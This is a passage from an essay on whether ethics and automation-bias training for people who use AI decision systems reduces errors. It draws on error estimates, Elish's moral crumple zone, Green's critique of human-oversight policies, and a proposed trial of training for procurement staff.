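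The estimate assumes that training does not make people reject more correct advice, but the Estonian lesson on ChatGPT did. If 800 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, the programme stops reducing errors once people reject correct advice about six percentage points more often right after training. The extra rejections then cancel out the five errors it prevents. The Estonian lesson raised such rejections by 18 points. With the same reach and persistence, that would add about 14 errors, and people would make more errors overall than with no training.

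The calculation also assumes that the people who take the course are typical. If courses are voluntary, they may attract people who are already careful and have fewer errors to prevent. But voluntary business ethics courses showed larger effects than compulsory ones, so it is unclear whether voluntary enrollment would raise or lower the result.

### Training the few who decide about others

The table counts every error equally, but a wrong answer about a holiday does much less damage than a wrongful eviction. Suppose that officials with high-stakes systems make up 2% of all users, and that their employers train 90% of them and repeat the course often enough to keep 80% of its effect. Errors among these officials would fall from 90 per 1,000 recommendations to about 53. The average across all users would fall only to just over 89.

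But if the same 2% of users were responsible for half of the serious harm, this programme would reduce the total by about 21%. The broad programme in the first row of the table would reduce it by about 6%, although it trains 11 times as many people. The 2% and the 50% are guesses, but even if the officials were responsible for only a fifth of the harm, training them would still reduce it more than the broad programme would.

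This is a good argument for starting with judges, benefits officers and doctors, whose employers can require attendance and check records afterwards. Training these professionals does little for people who consult chatbots in private. Those people's decisions are mostly about their own lives, so each mistake usually affects fewer people, but no institution reviews the advice or hears an appeal. Schools may be the only places where anyone can teach them the subject.

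### The moral crumple zone

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on users even if training works. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. But the operator can end up protecting the technology and the people who built it, by taking the blame for an accident she had little power to control.

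Education can make this worse. Suppose an agency buys a program that flags too many innocent people, gives its officers a two-hour course on automation bias, and expects each of them to handle 40 flags a day. When a newspaper finds a wrongly flagged cleaner who lost her home, the agency can produce a certificate showing that the officer knew the risks. Because of the course, people may ask why the officer didn't use her training rather than why the agency bought the program.

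Green (2022) extends the criticism to government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore provide false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject. Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

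Under this proposal, an agency would need to test whether trained officers catch unjust flags under their normal workload before it could count an ethics course as a safeguard. Few courses have been tested this way, so most would not yet qualify.

The criticism is strongest where the institution could fix the problem cheaply. In the estimate above, a supplier that removed a tenth of the wrong recommendations would reduce the 90 errors to 81, if people followed the same share of those that remained. That is a bigger improvement than the broad training programme achieves, and it doesn't depend on officers remembering their training. People might check a more accurate system less often, which would reduce the gain, but they would have to become much more careless to cancel it.

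However, an officer can accept more responsibility without reducing the supplier's. A hospital expects its doctors to notice a dangerous prescription and still blames the manufacturer when a drug is contaminated. Leo's encyclical also combines better teaching with accountability for companies. Training becomes an excuse when an institution offers it instead of fixing the system, or gives people duties without the time and authority to carry them out.

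### Who would run the better institutions

The best reply to Green and Elish is that institutions consist of people, who have to decide whether a supplier's evidence is any good and notice that "maximise savings" is an instruction to accept wrongful suspensions. Public review also achieves little if hardly anyone taking part can tell an accuracy rate from a rate of false accusations. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary inquiry and a data protection authority exposed what had gone wrong with childcare benefits. Both needed people who understood the system and thought its treatment of families was wrong.

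This gives education a different task from the one in most of the experiments. An officer must catch a bad recommendation among the 40 on her screen, while a procurement manager must ask, before signing the contract, how often the program wrongly flags people with foreign names. The manager has weeks to think, can demand data covering thousands of cases, and has no queue of claimants waiting. Moral reasoning, the skill that ethics courses improve most, may also be more useful to her, because she has to weigh savings against hardship openly rather than notice a problem in passing.

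Education could have a large effect through a few people in the right positions, even though its effect would be small if it depended on each user to resist bad advice. If a course persuades one manager to reject a harsh program, it protects every claimant whom the program would have flagged, including those whose officers never took a course.

But there is even less evidence for this reply than for the claim that courses will change users. The evaluations of AI ethics courses found that students felt better prepared to discuss the subject in public, but did not track whether they later demanded anything of an agency or a company. Computing students who had taken an ethics course were also more inclined to believe that technology alone can solve social problems, which would not obviously help them scrutinise a supplier. Many of the people who commissioned unfair systems were presumably well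 educated too.

A government could test the reply, since it buys software through hundreds of offices. It could randomly choose half of them to send their buyers and legal staff on a course about the ethics and failures of decision systems. Two years later, auditors who did not know which offices had taken part could check which contracts required separate error rates for different groups, limits on caseloads and a right of appeal. They could also compare how many people the purchased systems had wrongly flagged, because good contract terms may not be enforced.
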